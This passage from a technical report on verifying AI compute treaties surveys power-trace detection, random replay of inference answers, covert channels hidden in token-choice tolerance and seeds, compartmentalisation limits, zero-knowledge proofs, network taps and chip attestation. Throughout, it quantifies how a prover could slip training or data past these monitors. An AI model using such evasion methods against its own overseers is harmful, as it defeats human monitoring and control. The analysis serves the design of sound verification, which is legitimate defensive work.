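A verifier can measure power with its own instruments, whose readings the prover's software cannot falsify. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took ten million samples a second. They recorded 17 models during inference and three kinds of training, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that this method separates inference, training and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy and withstands many, but not all, attempts to disguise the workload. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a variant that compares the trace with the prover's declaration and with earlier recordings of permitted work.

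Probing every chip would be a large project, so Kimpson and colleagues studied a single meter on the power supply to a whole site. In ordinary training, all the chips compute together and then exchange gradients together, which makes the site's power draw rise and fall about once a second. Their detector tracks this rhythm as its speed changes. With five minutes of data, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter must take at least two readings a second.

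Only one of eight disguises defeated the detector over five-minute periods. In its strongest form it hid up to 73 percent of them, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of runs. In small training tests, the disguise also required 1.93 to 3.67 times as much computing to reach the same result, a slowdown that applies even to a prover that escapes detection.

These results come only from simulated power data. The detector also looks for a regular rhythm, which some other workloads also produce and which training might not always have. Batteries large enough to smooth a site's power draw would remove the signal. In an informal test in 2026, a programmer had an AI model write a training job whose power draw traced the outline of a reclining man. The likeness was imperfect, but it shows that a prover has some control over a power meter's readings.

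The methods therefore differ in what the verifier has to trust:

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Memory wipe (samdorey) | Limits on the prover's hashing speed and hidden memory | Parts tested, full rack extrapolated |
| Memory and timing tests (Monfared and colleagues) | The expected speeds of the prover's hardware | Tests on two chip models, no error rates |
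| Chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | The chip's own reports | 1,404 runs, up to eight chips at a time |
| Site power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | Its own meter, and no large hidden batteries | Simulation |

None of the training detectors would reliably detect a rack that generates rollouts for undeclared chips, because that rack runs only inference. Its power trace could closely match that of permitted work even if it ran an undeclared model. To limit this use of the declared chips, the verifier has to confirm that their computing time and memory go to the approved model, which means checking that the answers leaving the rack came from that model.

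## Replaying a sample of the traffic

The verifier needs to replay only a small sample of the answers that left a rack to check that the approved model produced them. The amount of training that replay prevents depends mostly on how exactly the second run repeats the first and on who owns the machine used for the replay.

### From recording to comparison

Devices on the rack's links record everything that goes in or out and compute hashes of it. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The prover keeps the data but can't alter it later without changing the hashes. The prover divides the record into input-output pairs, such as a prompt and its answer, and declares which program turned each input into its output. The verifier picks pairs at random, the prover supplies the data behind them, and a replay machine runs the program on each input. A pair fails if the data doesn't match its hash or the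 result doesn't match the recorded output.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* summarizes the principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". In that design, the prover also supplies a manifest listing which stretch of traffic contains which answer. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because a wrong entry would fail the replay. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) details the hashing step, used as evidence that a cluster ran no undeclared work. It leaves open what work an agreement should permit and how to find undeclared chips.

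The pairs have to cover every byte that leaves the rack, since any remainder would go unchecked. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lets nothing leave the data centre unless it belongs to a recorded input. It also requires the random draw to be secret and beyond the prover's influence, because a prover that could predict the draw would know which answers would not be checked. For the same reason, it is safer for both sides to fix a rule for dividing the traffic in advance than to let the prover divide it afterwards.

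### How many false answers escape

Suppose the verifier replays a share q of all answers and chooses each one independently. A single false answer escapes with probability 1 − q, so k false answers all escape with probability

(1 − q)^k

If the verifier replays a random fraction q of answers, the chance of missing all k false ones is (1 − q)^k. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, this must equal 0.05, so k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q), or about 3/q when q is small. If the verifier replays 0.1 percent of answers, k is about 2,994. The figures in the table hold if replaying a false answer always exposes it and an answer averages 2 kilobytes, the message size Rinberg and colleagues use.

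| Share of answers replayed | False answers for a 95% chance of detection | Data they could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 0.6 megabytes |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6 megabytes |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 600 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 6 terabytes |

The number of honest answers doesn't appear in the formula, so a prover that sends 3,000 false answers runs the same risk whether it hides them among a million honest ones or a trillion. Six megabytes is very little for training, because the compressed update for a model with a trillion weights takes 27 gigabytes, about 4,500 times as much.

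This depends on answers being small. If each answer could be a gigabyte of video, 3,000 of them would carry 3 terabytes. The verifier can set a maximum size, or sample answers in proportion to their length so that large ones are more likely to be checked.

Replaying an answer takes less computing than writing it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues explain in *DiFR* (2025) that the replay machine already has the full text, so it can process the prompt and the answer in one pass, as if both were a prompt. Chips process text three to five times faster this way than when writing it token by token. Replaying 0.1 percent of the answers would therefore use about 0.02 to 0.03 percent of the site's computing. Even if the verifier used a different make of chip and needed ten times as much computing to imitate the prover's arithmetic, replay would use only about 0.3 percent of the site's computing.

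False alarms are a bigger problem. At the writing speed in Scher and Thiergart's example, a million chips produce about 5.5 billion answers of 1,000 tokens a day, and the verifier would replay 5.5 million of them. If hardware faults corrupt one honest answer in a million, five or six honest answers fail every day. *A system overview* points out that a failed comparison doesn't show whether the cause was a cosmic ray, a software bug or a deliberate violation. An agreement that treats every failure as cheating will soon collapse, but if it excuses failures, a cheat can pass off violations as faults. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand how an investigation proceeds and how much more the prover must disclose at each stage.

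A verifier that waits for more evidence lets more false messages through. Rinberg and colleagues calculate how much traffic a verifier must sample to collect at least 1,000 false messages. At a sampling rate of 0.1 percent, this requirement raises k, the number of false messages sent, from 3,000 to just over a million. The data those messages could carry rises from 6 megabytes to about 2 gigabytes.

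### Why honest runs differ

The same model often gives different answers to the same prompt, in part because the software picks each token with some randomness. This is easy to handle because the prover can record the seed that generates the random numbers. Rounding is harder to handle because chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

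The order of additions depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many other requests the chip is handling at that moment. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, other people's requests can also affect which weights the chip uses. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can decide which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and every later token then follows from a different text. In a test cited by Karvonen and colleagues, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a model with 235 billion weights. The runs produced 80 different answers, even though the software always took the most likely token instead of choosing at random.

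Karvonen and colleagues get around this by not regenerating the answer. The replay machine reads the recorded text and works out, at each position, which token should have come next after the text that is actually there. One early difference then doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Much inference software chooses the token with the highest value of

ℓ + T × g

where ℓ is the model's score for the token, T is a setting called temperature that controls how much chance matters, and g is a random number generated from the seed. A verifier with the seed can compute the same g for every token. If its winner differs from the recorded token, it measures the gap between their two values. Rounding produces small gaps, whereas a different model or an arbitrary choice of token tends to produce large ones.

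This method was tested on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and at the other positions usually only two or three tokens were possible. About 300 tokens were enough to tell a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight, with almost no errors. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the verifier accepted results from several types of chip as honest, the standard test could no longer detect the smallest changes in the 30-billion-weight model, but it could when the prover and verifier used the same hardware and software.

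These experiments tested for mistakes and shortcuts by commercial providers, such as serving a version of a model that is cheaper to run. They didn't cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

Checks that ignore the seed are much weaker. One kind measures only how likely the text is under the approved model, and Karvonen and colleagues brought its accuracy close to guessing by adjusting a single setting. Another kind compares fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. It can detect a compressed model from just two tokens, but any text run through the approved model produces valid fingerprints, whether or not the model wrote it, so this check does not limit hidden data.

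### The tolerance as a covert channel

Because honest runs differ, the verifier has to accept some mismatches. A prover that controls the software can use that tolerance as a covert channel by encoding information in its choice among acceptable tokens. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if the verifier would accept any of A tokens at some position, the choice carries at most log₂ A bits, which is zero for one acceptable token and one bit for two.

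In the experiments, rounding left the next token undetermined at about 2 percent of positions. With two options at each, an answer could carry about 0.02 hidden bits per token. A free choice of token carries about 17 bits, so the hidden channel has about 0.12 percent of that capacity.

Their measured limit is looser, at just under 0.5 percent for a model with 30 billion weights. About 0.1 percent of honest tokens received the most suspicious possible score. Rejecting all of these would cause constant false alarms, so the verifier tolerates a small number of odd tokens if they were among the model's top few candidates, which restricts how much information each one can carry. Rinberg and colleagues give the false alarm rate as under 1 in 100 in one place and 1 in 10,000 in another. The difference matters because at 1 in 100, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain five flagged tokens on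 average.

The method is designed for a company that suspects an intruder of stealing its model through the answers. With 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, an intruder could send out a one-terabyte model in about a day without the check, but would need more than 200 days with it. Under a treaty, the company itself is the suspect. The calculation stays the same, but it assumes that the traffic log is accurate, that the sample is drawn at random, and that data can't leave by another route, such as the timing of packets. These assumptions are much harder to satisfy when the company being checked owns the building.

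Rinberg and colleagues' result, 0.5 percent, is half the slack that *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives for current prototypes, but 50 times its target of 0.01 percent. Meeting that target would allow a model only one two-way choice in about 600 tokens, compared with one in 50 in Rinberg and colleagues' experiments.

The table applies these shares to the earlier example of a million chips training one model with a trillion weights, using the loosest cap discussed, 10 megabytes per second per rack.

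| Outgoing data the verifier can't confirm | Bandwidth left for updates | Slowdown | Training left in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10 megabytes per second | 9 | 1.4e27 FLOP |
| 1% | 100 kilobytes per second | 910 | 1.4e25 FLOP |
| 0.5% | 50 kilobytes per second | 1,800 | 6.9e24 FLOP |
| 0.01% | 1 kilobyte per second | 13,900 | 9.1e23 FLOP |

In the last row, the slowdown formula gives 91,000, but the prover could train in a single rack without any exchange, which limits the slowdown to 13,900. The table also assumes that the prover uses the channel to its theoretical limit, which would be difficult.

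Even 1 percent slack brings ordinary training close to the thousandfold target. The stricter slack target of 0.01 percent matters mainly for reinforcement learning.

Reducing the tolerance limits hidden data far more than checking more answers does. One rack sending hidden data at 100 kilobytes per second could send as much in a minute as 3,000 completely false answers would carry. A verifier that already replays one answer in a thousand gains little by replaying one in a hundred.

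The 2 percent figure comes from ordinary conversations, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that some prompts may leave more positions undetermined. The choice of seed can also carry data, up to 64 bits per answer if the prover may pick any 64-bit seed. That is about 0.4 percent of the capacity of a 1,000-token answer. The verifier can prevent this by requiring that seeds be drawn in a way the prover doesn't control.

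### Making inference repeat exactly

The covert channel in the choice of tokens would disappear if every run gave the same result. Software can achieve this by always adding numbers in the same order, regardless of how many other requests the chip is handling. Karvonen and colleagues note that the verifier could then run the model once and require an exact match, provided the model, the software and the type of chip are fixed.

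Such software appears to reduce speed only modestly. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines Lab both use it in their own training. DeepSeek describes the slowdown as minimal, and Thinking Machines Lab puts it at 5 percent. The inference software for DeepSeek's V4 model also gives the same result whatever else is in the batch. No comparable figures exist for the largest American services, whose software may rely more on shortcuts that change the order of the arithmetic.

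An operator could instead keep its fast software and record how the software grouped requests, so the replay machine can repeat the additions in the same order. This may cause little or no slowdown, but it makes the record larger and works only if the software has no steps whose order varies unpredictably.

On a million chips, a 5 percent loss equals the output of 50,000 chips. That is a large loss, but accepting it would remove most of the slack that separates current prototypes from the 0.01 percent target. It would also make false alarms easier to explain, since the only causes left other than cheating would be faults and errors in the record. The requirement to fix the type of chip is harder to meet under a treaty, because a government that distrusts the prover's chips will want to replay the work on its own chips, which would have to reproduce the rounding of the prover's chips exactly.

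### A replay machine the verifier trusts

Replay uses the prover's weights, code and customer conversations, so the two sides have to decide who handles them. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes three ways to keep them confidential. The verifier's machine can run the replay inside an enclosure the prover controls, the prover's machine can run it inside an enclosure the verifier controls, or the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof.

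If the verifier supplies the machine, it knows exactly which program runs and can inspect the code and the weights. It then needs to decide whether the program trains a model. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide this correctly for every program. The prover could also disguise its code's purpose or use a training method that the verifier has never seen.

The simplest solution is a list of approved programs and weights. The replay machine then checks only that the program is on the list. Experts judge each program once, before approving it, and can reject anything they don't understand. However, operators update their inference software often, and each update would need approval. The parties could speed up approval by requiring each program to be written as a fixed sequence of mathematical operations with no open-ended loops. Such programs are easier to analyse, though telling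 a backward pass from a forward pass could still be hard.

Replay makes the classification less critical because each replay starts from the approved weights, so an answer from secretly changed weights will usually fail the check. A program could still change weights within a single task and discard them afterwards, but a limit on the computing per task would keep such changes small.

The prover risks a leak, because the replay machine belongs to a rival and reads confidential material inside the prover's data centre. *A system overview* proposes isolating the machine from all networks and letting it release only a report in an agreed format. By one estimate, physical isolation could limit any covert channel out of the enclosure to a few kilobits per second for less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost. This would protect the model's weights much better than the prover's methods. At one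 kilobit per second, a model with a trillion weights at one byte each would take about 250 years to leak. But the same channel could carry 11 megabytes a day, which is enough for a good deal of source code or many private conversations, and a valuable idea for a better algorithm might fit on a page.

A trusted machine also helps the verifier interpret power readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the largest amount of hidden computing that a power trace can't exclude, as a fraction of a machine's declared capacity. Based on measurements of Nvidia A100s, the fraction is 1.16 in the worst case, so power readings alone may not exclude any hidden work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41. If the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions, and the prover accepts further restrictions,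 the fraction falls to 0.059. For a million chips over a year, that leaves 7.4e26 FLOP, 37 times GPT-4's training compute. This bound limits the work done inside the racks, whereas replaying the answers limits what can leave them.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a detector that had learned only from reference recordings of idle and inference workloads flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways. The detector could fail without warning if the operator had been training while those recordings were made. The verifier could avoid this by making the recordings on its own replay machine, provided that machine used the same type of chip.

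### Limits on each task

If the prover owns the replay machine, it keeps its secrets, but the verifier can no longer see what program runs. The verifier sees only hashes, the size of each input and output, and how much computing power the machine had available. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that this information can be enough to rule out a large training run, because inference naturally has a property that frontier training lacks.

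A workload is compartmentalised if its traffic can be divided into input-output pairs, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, such that for every pair:

- the input x is smaller than a fixed limit
- the output y is smaller than a fixed limit
- the computation that turns x into y uses no more than a fixed amount of computing.

Each computation starts from the same frozen weights and code, which the prover commits to beforehand. To check a pair, the verifier gives the prover's machine the frozen state and the input, allows it a fixed amount of compute, and checks whether the output has the right hash. Changing even one token changes the hash, so this check requires inference to be exactly reproducible.

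Ordinary inference fits within tight limits. A conversation of a million tokens is about 2 megabytes of text, and running a model on it takes 2 million FLOP per weight. Training on a trillion tokens, a small amount for a modern model, takes about 2 terabytes of text and 6 trillion FLOP per weight. If the limits were set to fit that conversation, training would exceed the input limit by a factor of a million and the computing limit by a factor of three million.

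The prover might divide the run into steps that are each as small as a conversation. Each step then has to start from the result of the previous one, which isn't in the frozen state. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, the weights and optimiser state together take up roughly 10 to 20 terabytes. As an input, they would be 5 million to 10 million times the 2-megabyte limit.

Compression narrows this gap but doesn't close it. At 2 bits per weight, the changes to a trillion weights would take up 250 gigabytes, still 125,000 times the limit. The prover could instead describe the new weights by the text that produced them, but each task would then have to repeat the entire training run so far from the frozen state. A computing limit that allows inference on a million tokens allows training on only about 330,000. This strongly supports the argument, because it holds for any training method that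 has to process its text again to recover its results.

The argument is weaker for small changes to a finished model. A compact adapter may be close in size to the input limit. Forward-only fine-tuning is a particular concern because it compares models by single scores, and its results may take far less data to describe than the weights do. Tight limits should therefore count as a bound on pre-training and other large runs, but not on fine-tuning.

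Larger tasks also reduce the margin. An agent that reads 1,000 screenshots of 500 kilobytes each takes in 500 megabytes, 250 times the limit for a long conversation. A limit that permits such agents is only 4,000 times smaller than the text of a trillion-token training run. Agents that work for weeks would need a higher computing limit too.

Rollouts for reinforcement learning meet every condition, because each is a short prompt, a moderately long answer and a small amount of computing. The frozen state helps somewhat, because the declared chips can't generate rollouts with updated weights unless the prover commits to a new state. An agreement that allowed one new state a month would allow at most twelve versions of the model a year. But the prover could put the result of a training run into each new state, and the verifier can't inspect the weights to find out. The parties would have to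 limit how often the state may change, or examine each new state by other means.

The proposal is claimed to hold even against training algorithms designed to defeat it. The gap of about six orders of magnitude makes this claim plausible for pre-training, but the argument rests on known quantities of data and computing, and no one has yet tested the claim on a working cluster.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

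A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover show that a committed program turned a given input into a given output, without revealing the program's weights. The verifier checks the proof with a short calculation and needs no replay machine, so it would get the assurance of a trusted machine with almost none of the leakage.

The drawback is the time it takes to produce the proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights, after 986 seconds of preparation. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. In a small 2026 experiment with tiny models, proving that a model had produced a token took over a million times longer than the original forward pass. The factor could be quite different for a large model.

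The prover can prove only a sample of its tokens, although experts usually conclude that such proofs are impractical. If a proof takes a million times the original computation and the prover sets aside 0.1 percent of its computing for proofs, it can prove one token in a billion. Suppose the verifier picks those tokens at random after the prover has committed to its answers. If about 3 billion tokens are false, the verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. At two bytes each, those false tokens could carry 6 gigabytes, less than a quarter of a single compressed update for a model with a trillion weights. This would be a strong bound because it covers all the racks over the whole period.

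Long conversations make this bound much weaker. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the proof has to cover their calculations too. With an average of 10,000 earlier tokens, proving one token takes another 10,000 times as much computing, and the prover can check only one token in 10 trillion. Up to 30 trillion false tokens could then pass, carrying 60 terabytes, or about 2,200 compressed updates. That is 1.5 percent of everything a million chips could write in a year at the speed in Scher and Thiergart's example. Proving a whole answer at once would spread the computing across its tokens, but a prover could then concentrate its false tokens in a few answers, so the worst case stays the same. Setting aside 1 percent of the computing for proofs instead of 0.1 percent would cut the 60 terabytes to 6.

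Rounding also complicates proofs, because proof systems handle whole numbers more easily than the rounded fractions that AI chips use. In the small experiment, proving a whole-number version of the model was about ten times faster, but its top-ranked token sometimes differed from the one the chips produced. Accepting these differences left room for about 0.3 hidden bits per token, fifteen times as much as the two-way choices in Rinberg and colleagues' experiments.

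Programmers also make mistakes when writing proof systems. If they leave out one of the conditions that a valid calculation must satisfy, a prover can produce a proof of a false statement that the verifier accepts. Other projects have repeatedly found such errors. A treaty would need a proof system that both governments had examined thoroughly, and a way to replace it quickly.

Better proof systems could make such proofs practical. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) disputes the view that their overhead rules them out at the largest scale. The paper covers proofs of facts about a training run, such as how much computing it used, which developers now report without any technical check. These proofs would suit an agreement that allows training below a threshold. For racks restricted to inference, the parties would still have to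 agree on what the proof should establish. It could show that the program was on an approved list, or that each task stayed within the limits on data and computing, in which case nobody outside the prover's staff would need to read the program.

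## When a state controls the chips and the software

Every measure so far relies on some fact about the prover's equipment, such as the speed of its chips or the route of its cables. A state with its own chip engineers could change that equipment before it reaches the data centre.

### What a state could falsify

Chip speed matters most for the accounts of computing time. If a state's chips ran 50 percent faster than declared, its declared work could appear to fill every chip-hour while a third of the real capacity went to something else. The verifier can use its own power meter to set an upper limit on speed. An H100 performs about 1e15 operations per second on 700 watts, and Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2.25e15 on 1,000 watts. If the state has nothing more efficient than a B200, chips declared as H100s could therefore be up to about 1.6 times as fast as declared on the same power.

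Chips also contain firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip and runs its sensors. A state that writes its own firmware can decide what the chip reports about its identity, temperature, power use and memory. Data in undeclared memory would survive a wipe, because the verifier would never ask the rack to fill that memory.

A hidden link out of a rack would do the most damage. The bandwidth cap, memory wipes and replay all depend on the verifier observing everything that enters or leaves the rack, so one unknown cable weakens all three. In the example of a million chips running for a year, hidden links on 1 percent of racks would let those racks train together at full speed, for a total of 1.3e26 FLOP, about six times GPT-4's training compute.

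The table shows what the verifier must trust for each measure and how much training capacity would be left in the same example if that trust were misplaced. The accounting row assumes that declared work fills 95 percent of the declared capacity.

| Measure | What the verifier has to trust | What remains if that trust fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-only chip | The silicon matches the approved design | 1.3e28 FLOP, the full capacity |
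| Bandwidth cap | The limiter works and the rack has no other links | 1.3e28 FLOP if every limiter fails |
| Memory wipe | The declared memory size, and the chips' speed at calculating the filler | 1.3e28 FLOP in total, but at most 9.1e23 in a run confined to one rack |
| Accounting for computing time | The declared speed of the chips | 6.9e27 FLOP if they are 50 percent faster |
| Replay | A complete record, an unpredictable sample and a sound replay machine | 1.4e27 FLOP, if a cap of 10 megabytes per second still holds |

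An inference-only chip gives no protection once the verifier stops trusting it. A cap and a replay check can run on equipment the verifier supplies, so they can still work even if the chip does not operate as claimed, as long as the wiring is complete. Proposals for agreements between rival states therefore focus on the edge of the rack.

### Cankaya's design rule

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya at MIRI, starts from the view that rival states can't realistically build a complex chip that both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Inspecting a finished chip isn't enough, because researchers have shown that a factory can add a malicious function by changing only the chemical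 treatment of the silicon. This leaves the layout unchanged and is very hard to see even with an electron microscope.

Cankaya therefore treats any processor as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the side relying on it made it domestically. Each government supplies its own computers. The two sides have to agree only on parts that carry signals without processing them, such as glass fibre, and on the enclosures around them. Either side can take these apart and see that they contain no logic.

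The design, like Shavit's, assumes a covert adversary, a prover that cheats only if it can still look compliant. Such a prover has no incentive to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This makes the verifier's task easier, because a single failed attempt can expose the prover. But as Cankaya acknowledges, a state could build a replica of the whole system and practise on it in secret until an attack worked reliably. The attack would still have to get past every layer at once and keep the verifier's devices producing plausible output, since the verifier would notice if the output stopped.

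### From the tap to the evaluation site

A tap copies the traffic on a link. On optical fibre, this takes only a splitter, two strands of glass fused so that some of the light passes into each. An inspector can check one with a microscope. Copper cables are much harder to tap. Cankaya (2026) explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a copper tap has to digitise the signal and send it on, and expects at least a year of preparation before anyone could manufacture one.

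Network traffic also includes packet headers and small variations in timing, which could carry data that never appears in a prompt or answer. A device called an active warden prevents this by rewriting the headers and re-timing the packets. The most advanced one that Cankaya knows of runs on a reprogrammed network switch. A treaty would probably need one with its logic fixed in hardware, which he says nobody has built yet.

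The verifier's hashing device sits behind the tap and sees all the prover's traffic, so the prover needs to know that only hashes come out of it. The device has fixed circuits and, if possible, no software, and it groups and hashes packets without interpreting their contents. It doesn't add timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry hidden information. Instead, both sides record when they receive each hash.

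The prover checks the device using a splitter on its output, which gives the prover a copy of every hash to compare with hashes computed from its own records. The light could still carry a message in its timing or colour, so the prover's equipment converts the signal to electricity and sends it on as new light, at times the prover chooses. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which checks that the prover forwarded every hash unchanged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes placing such taps on all the wires that carry information between the cluster and the outside world.

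Later, the verifier sends its random selection of hashes to an evaluation site inside the prover's data centre. The selection travels over a one-way link, with only a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other.

The evaluation site connects to outside networks only through these controlled links. It contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, each built from different hardware and software. All three receive the data behind the selected hashes and replay the work. If their results agree, the site releases a report. Otherwise, nothing leaves the site and the parties investigate.

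Replaying a large model takes more computing power than a simple trusted machine can provide. Cankaya suggests letting an untrusted AI chip do the heavy work under the control of a small trusted computer. The small computer gives the chip the input, withholds the output the prover recorded, and compares the chip's result with that output itself. Without the recorded output, the chip can match it only by doing the calculation. This would allow replay on the same type of chip the prover used, which makes it easier to reproduce the rounding exactly.

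Arms control offers a precedent for the evaluation site. CIVET, a system for inspecting nuclear warheads, ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could examine. It analysed radiation readings from a warhead and gave the inspectors only a yes or no. Replaying a language model takes far more computation, so the AI version needs several computers that check one another.

If the sample passes, the evaluation site can report just the hashes it checked. But a malicious device could return a wrong result on purpose, which would block the report and so leak one bit to the verifier. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on how many faults they will tolerate. One fault a day would leak at most 365 bits a year, or about 46 bytes. That is far less data than a model's weights, but a single bit could answer a well-chosen question about the prover's military projects.

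### Cost and leakage

Cankaya's working paper sets a target of keeping the whole retrofit below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent. In his note on taps, he estimates that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's cost, and taps on internal links about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a site that cost 40 billion dollars, that is less than 4 million dollars for the outside links and 80 to 600 million dollars for the internal ones.

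The low estimate depends on how much traffic crosses the outside links. Cankaya assumes that this traffic is at most a hundred times the size of the prompts and answers, and lists its actual composition as an open question.

Taps around a whole building, like anti-theft limits, would miss traffic between the racks inside it, so the verifier needs taps around each rack or small group of racks. For inference, Cankaya thinks a monitored group could be as small as a few hundred chips and still keep the largest transfers inside it. A million chips would then need several thousand groups, so the taps would probably cost more than the lowest estimate.

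The prover might also get data past the taps without a cable, through physical side channels such as radio signals, sound and electrical noise on power lines. The verifier can weaken these signals with enclosures and filters, or drown them out with noise. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* combines cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, and estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 percent of the monitored cluster.

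Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep these channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a rack would need almost seven years to send a 27-gigabyte update for a trillion-weight model, so leakage at this rate hardly matters for training that relies on exchanging updates.

Rollouts are much smaller. At the rate in Reflection AI's training of Beam, a rack of rollout chips generates about 3,500 tokens per second. If training used one rollout in sixteen and compression reduced each token to one bit, the text would need only about 220 bits per second, which a one-kilobit-per-second channel could carry. Sending new weights into the rack would still be slow, since even a 5-gigabyte adapter would take more than a year. Leakage at this rate could supply rollouts from the approved model, but hardly any from a model that was still learning.

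The evaluation site needs much stricter protection, because the verifier's own programmable computers handle the prover's secrets there. Cankaya warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter. However, the site could be as small as three racks, which makes expensive shielding and constant guarding more affordable than at a whole data centre.

### Tap prototypes

Network taps are already common outside AI. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to copy, timestamp and record traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. Deutsche Börse wants those records to be accurate, but a treaty needs taps that keep working even when the building's owner doesn't want them to.

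Amodo Design tested whether ordinary equipment could hash the traffic on a 400-gigabit-per-second link. Such a link carries 595 million packets per second at the smallest packet size. The engineers sent traffic from one server to another, which had a 32-core AMD processor and hashed the packets as they arrived. Two of the hashing methods kept up with the link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but none kept up when packets were 512 bytes or smaller.

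A data processing unit would have been smaller and cheaper, but its hashing hardware levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second. Amodo's engineers concluded that a full server on every link would probably be unacceptable at sites with more than 10,000 links. They next plan to try an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a customer can configure after manufacture.

The tests also showed that 64-bit hashes are too short. At the highest packet rate, two different packets would share a hash after about nine seconds on average, and the verifier could no longer tell which of them had crossed the link. With 128-bit hashes, this would take more than a thousand years on average. The engineers think the most important open question is exactly which bytes to hash so that the prover can reproduce them later.

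A bandwidth cap would make hashing far easier. A rack limited to 10 megabytes per second sends 5,000 times less data than the link in Amodo's test, so small, simple hardware could easily hash it. The verifier would need fast hashing only for the inward link that loads models and for any internal links it chose to monitor. Recording would also take less storage. At the cap, a rack produces about 315 terabytes of outgoing data in a year, which an uncapped 400-gigabit link can carry in under two hours.

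Amodo is now building a pilot system that combines taps with recomputation. Ulyssean, a start-up founded in 2025, also builds hardware and software for AI data centres, though its profile at Entrepreneur First, a start-up investor, gives no details of a tap. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a testbed with sixteen AI chips in two servers, where outsiders can try to defeat verification equipment. The company says that the testbed is not a treaty-grade system and that nobody has solved how to scale it to 100,000 chips. It expects the greatest difficulties to be the number of devices on the links and ensuring that each is properly installed.

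### Guarantees inside the chip

Security features in the chips could give more detailed evidence than a tap. With attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that is meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs there. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that the two together can prove to an outsider which code is running inside a GPU. This would directly answer the verifier's main question. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error of any technical method.

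In 2025, several research groups published physical attacks that broke the leading trusted execution environments. Manufacturers designed these environments mainly to protect a cloud customer's data from remote attackers and dishonest software. Under a treaty, however, the prover owns the building and can work on the hardware for months. Cankaya writes that a foreign government is also unlikely to trust a commercial chipmaker to resist pressure from the chipmaker's own government. A verifier facing a state should therefore not count attestation toward the bound unless another method confirms it.

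Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are meant to strengthen this approach. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors an AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both and responds to tampering, for example by erasing the keys the chip needs to operate. In the interlock version, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor. Under one possible rule, the guarantee processors would count the FLOP that many connected chips perform on the same job, which is close to the quantity a training agreement needs to limit.

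The same study considers weaker versions that owners could add sooner, including firmware changes and repurposed network cards. It suggests that hardware of this kind could be ready by 2027, but the public evidence is still mostly designs and early prototypes. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a dedicated, publicly funded research programme along the lines of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Lucid Computing's list of work for its testbed includes prototypes of a network card and a server control module.

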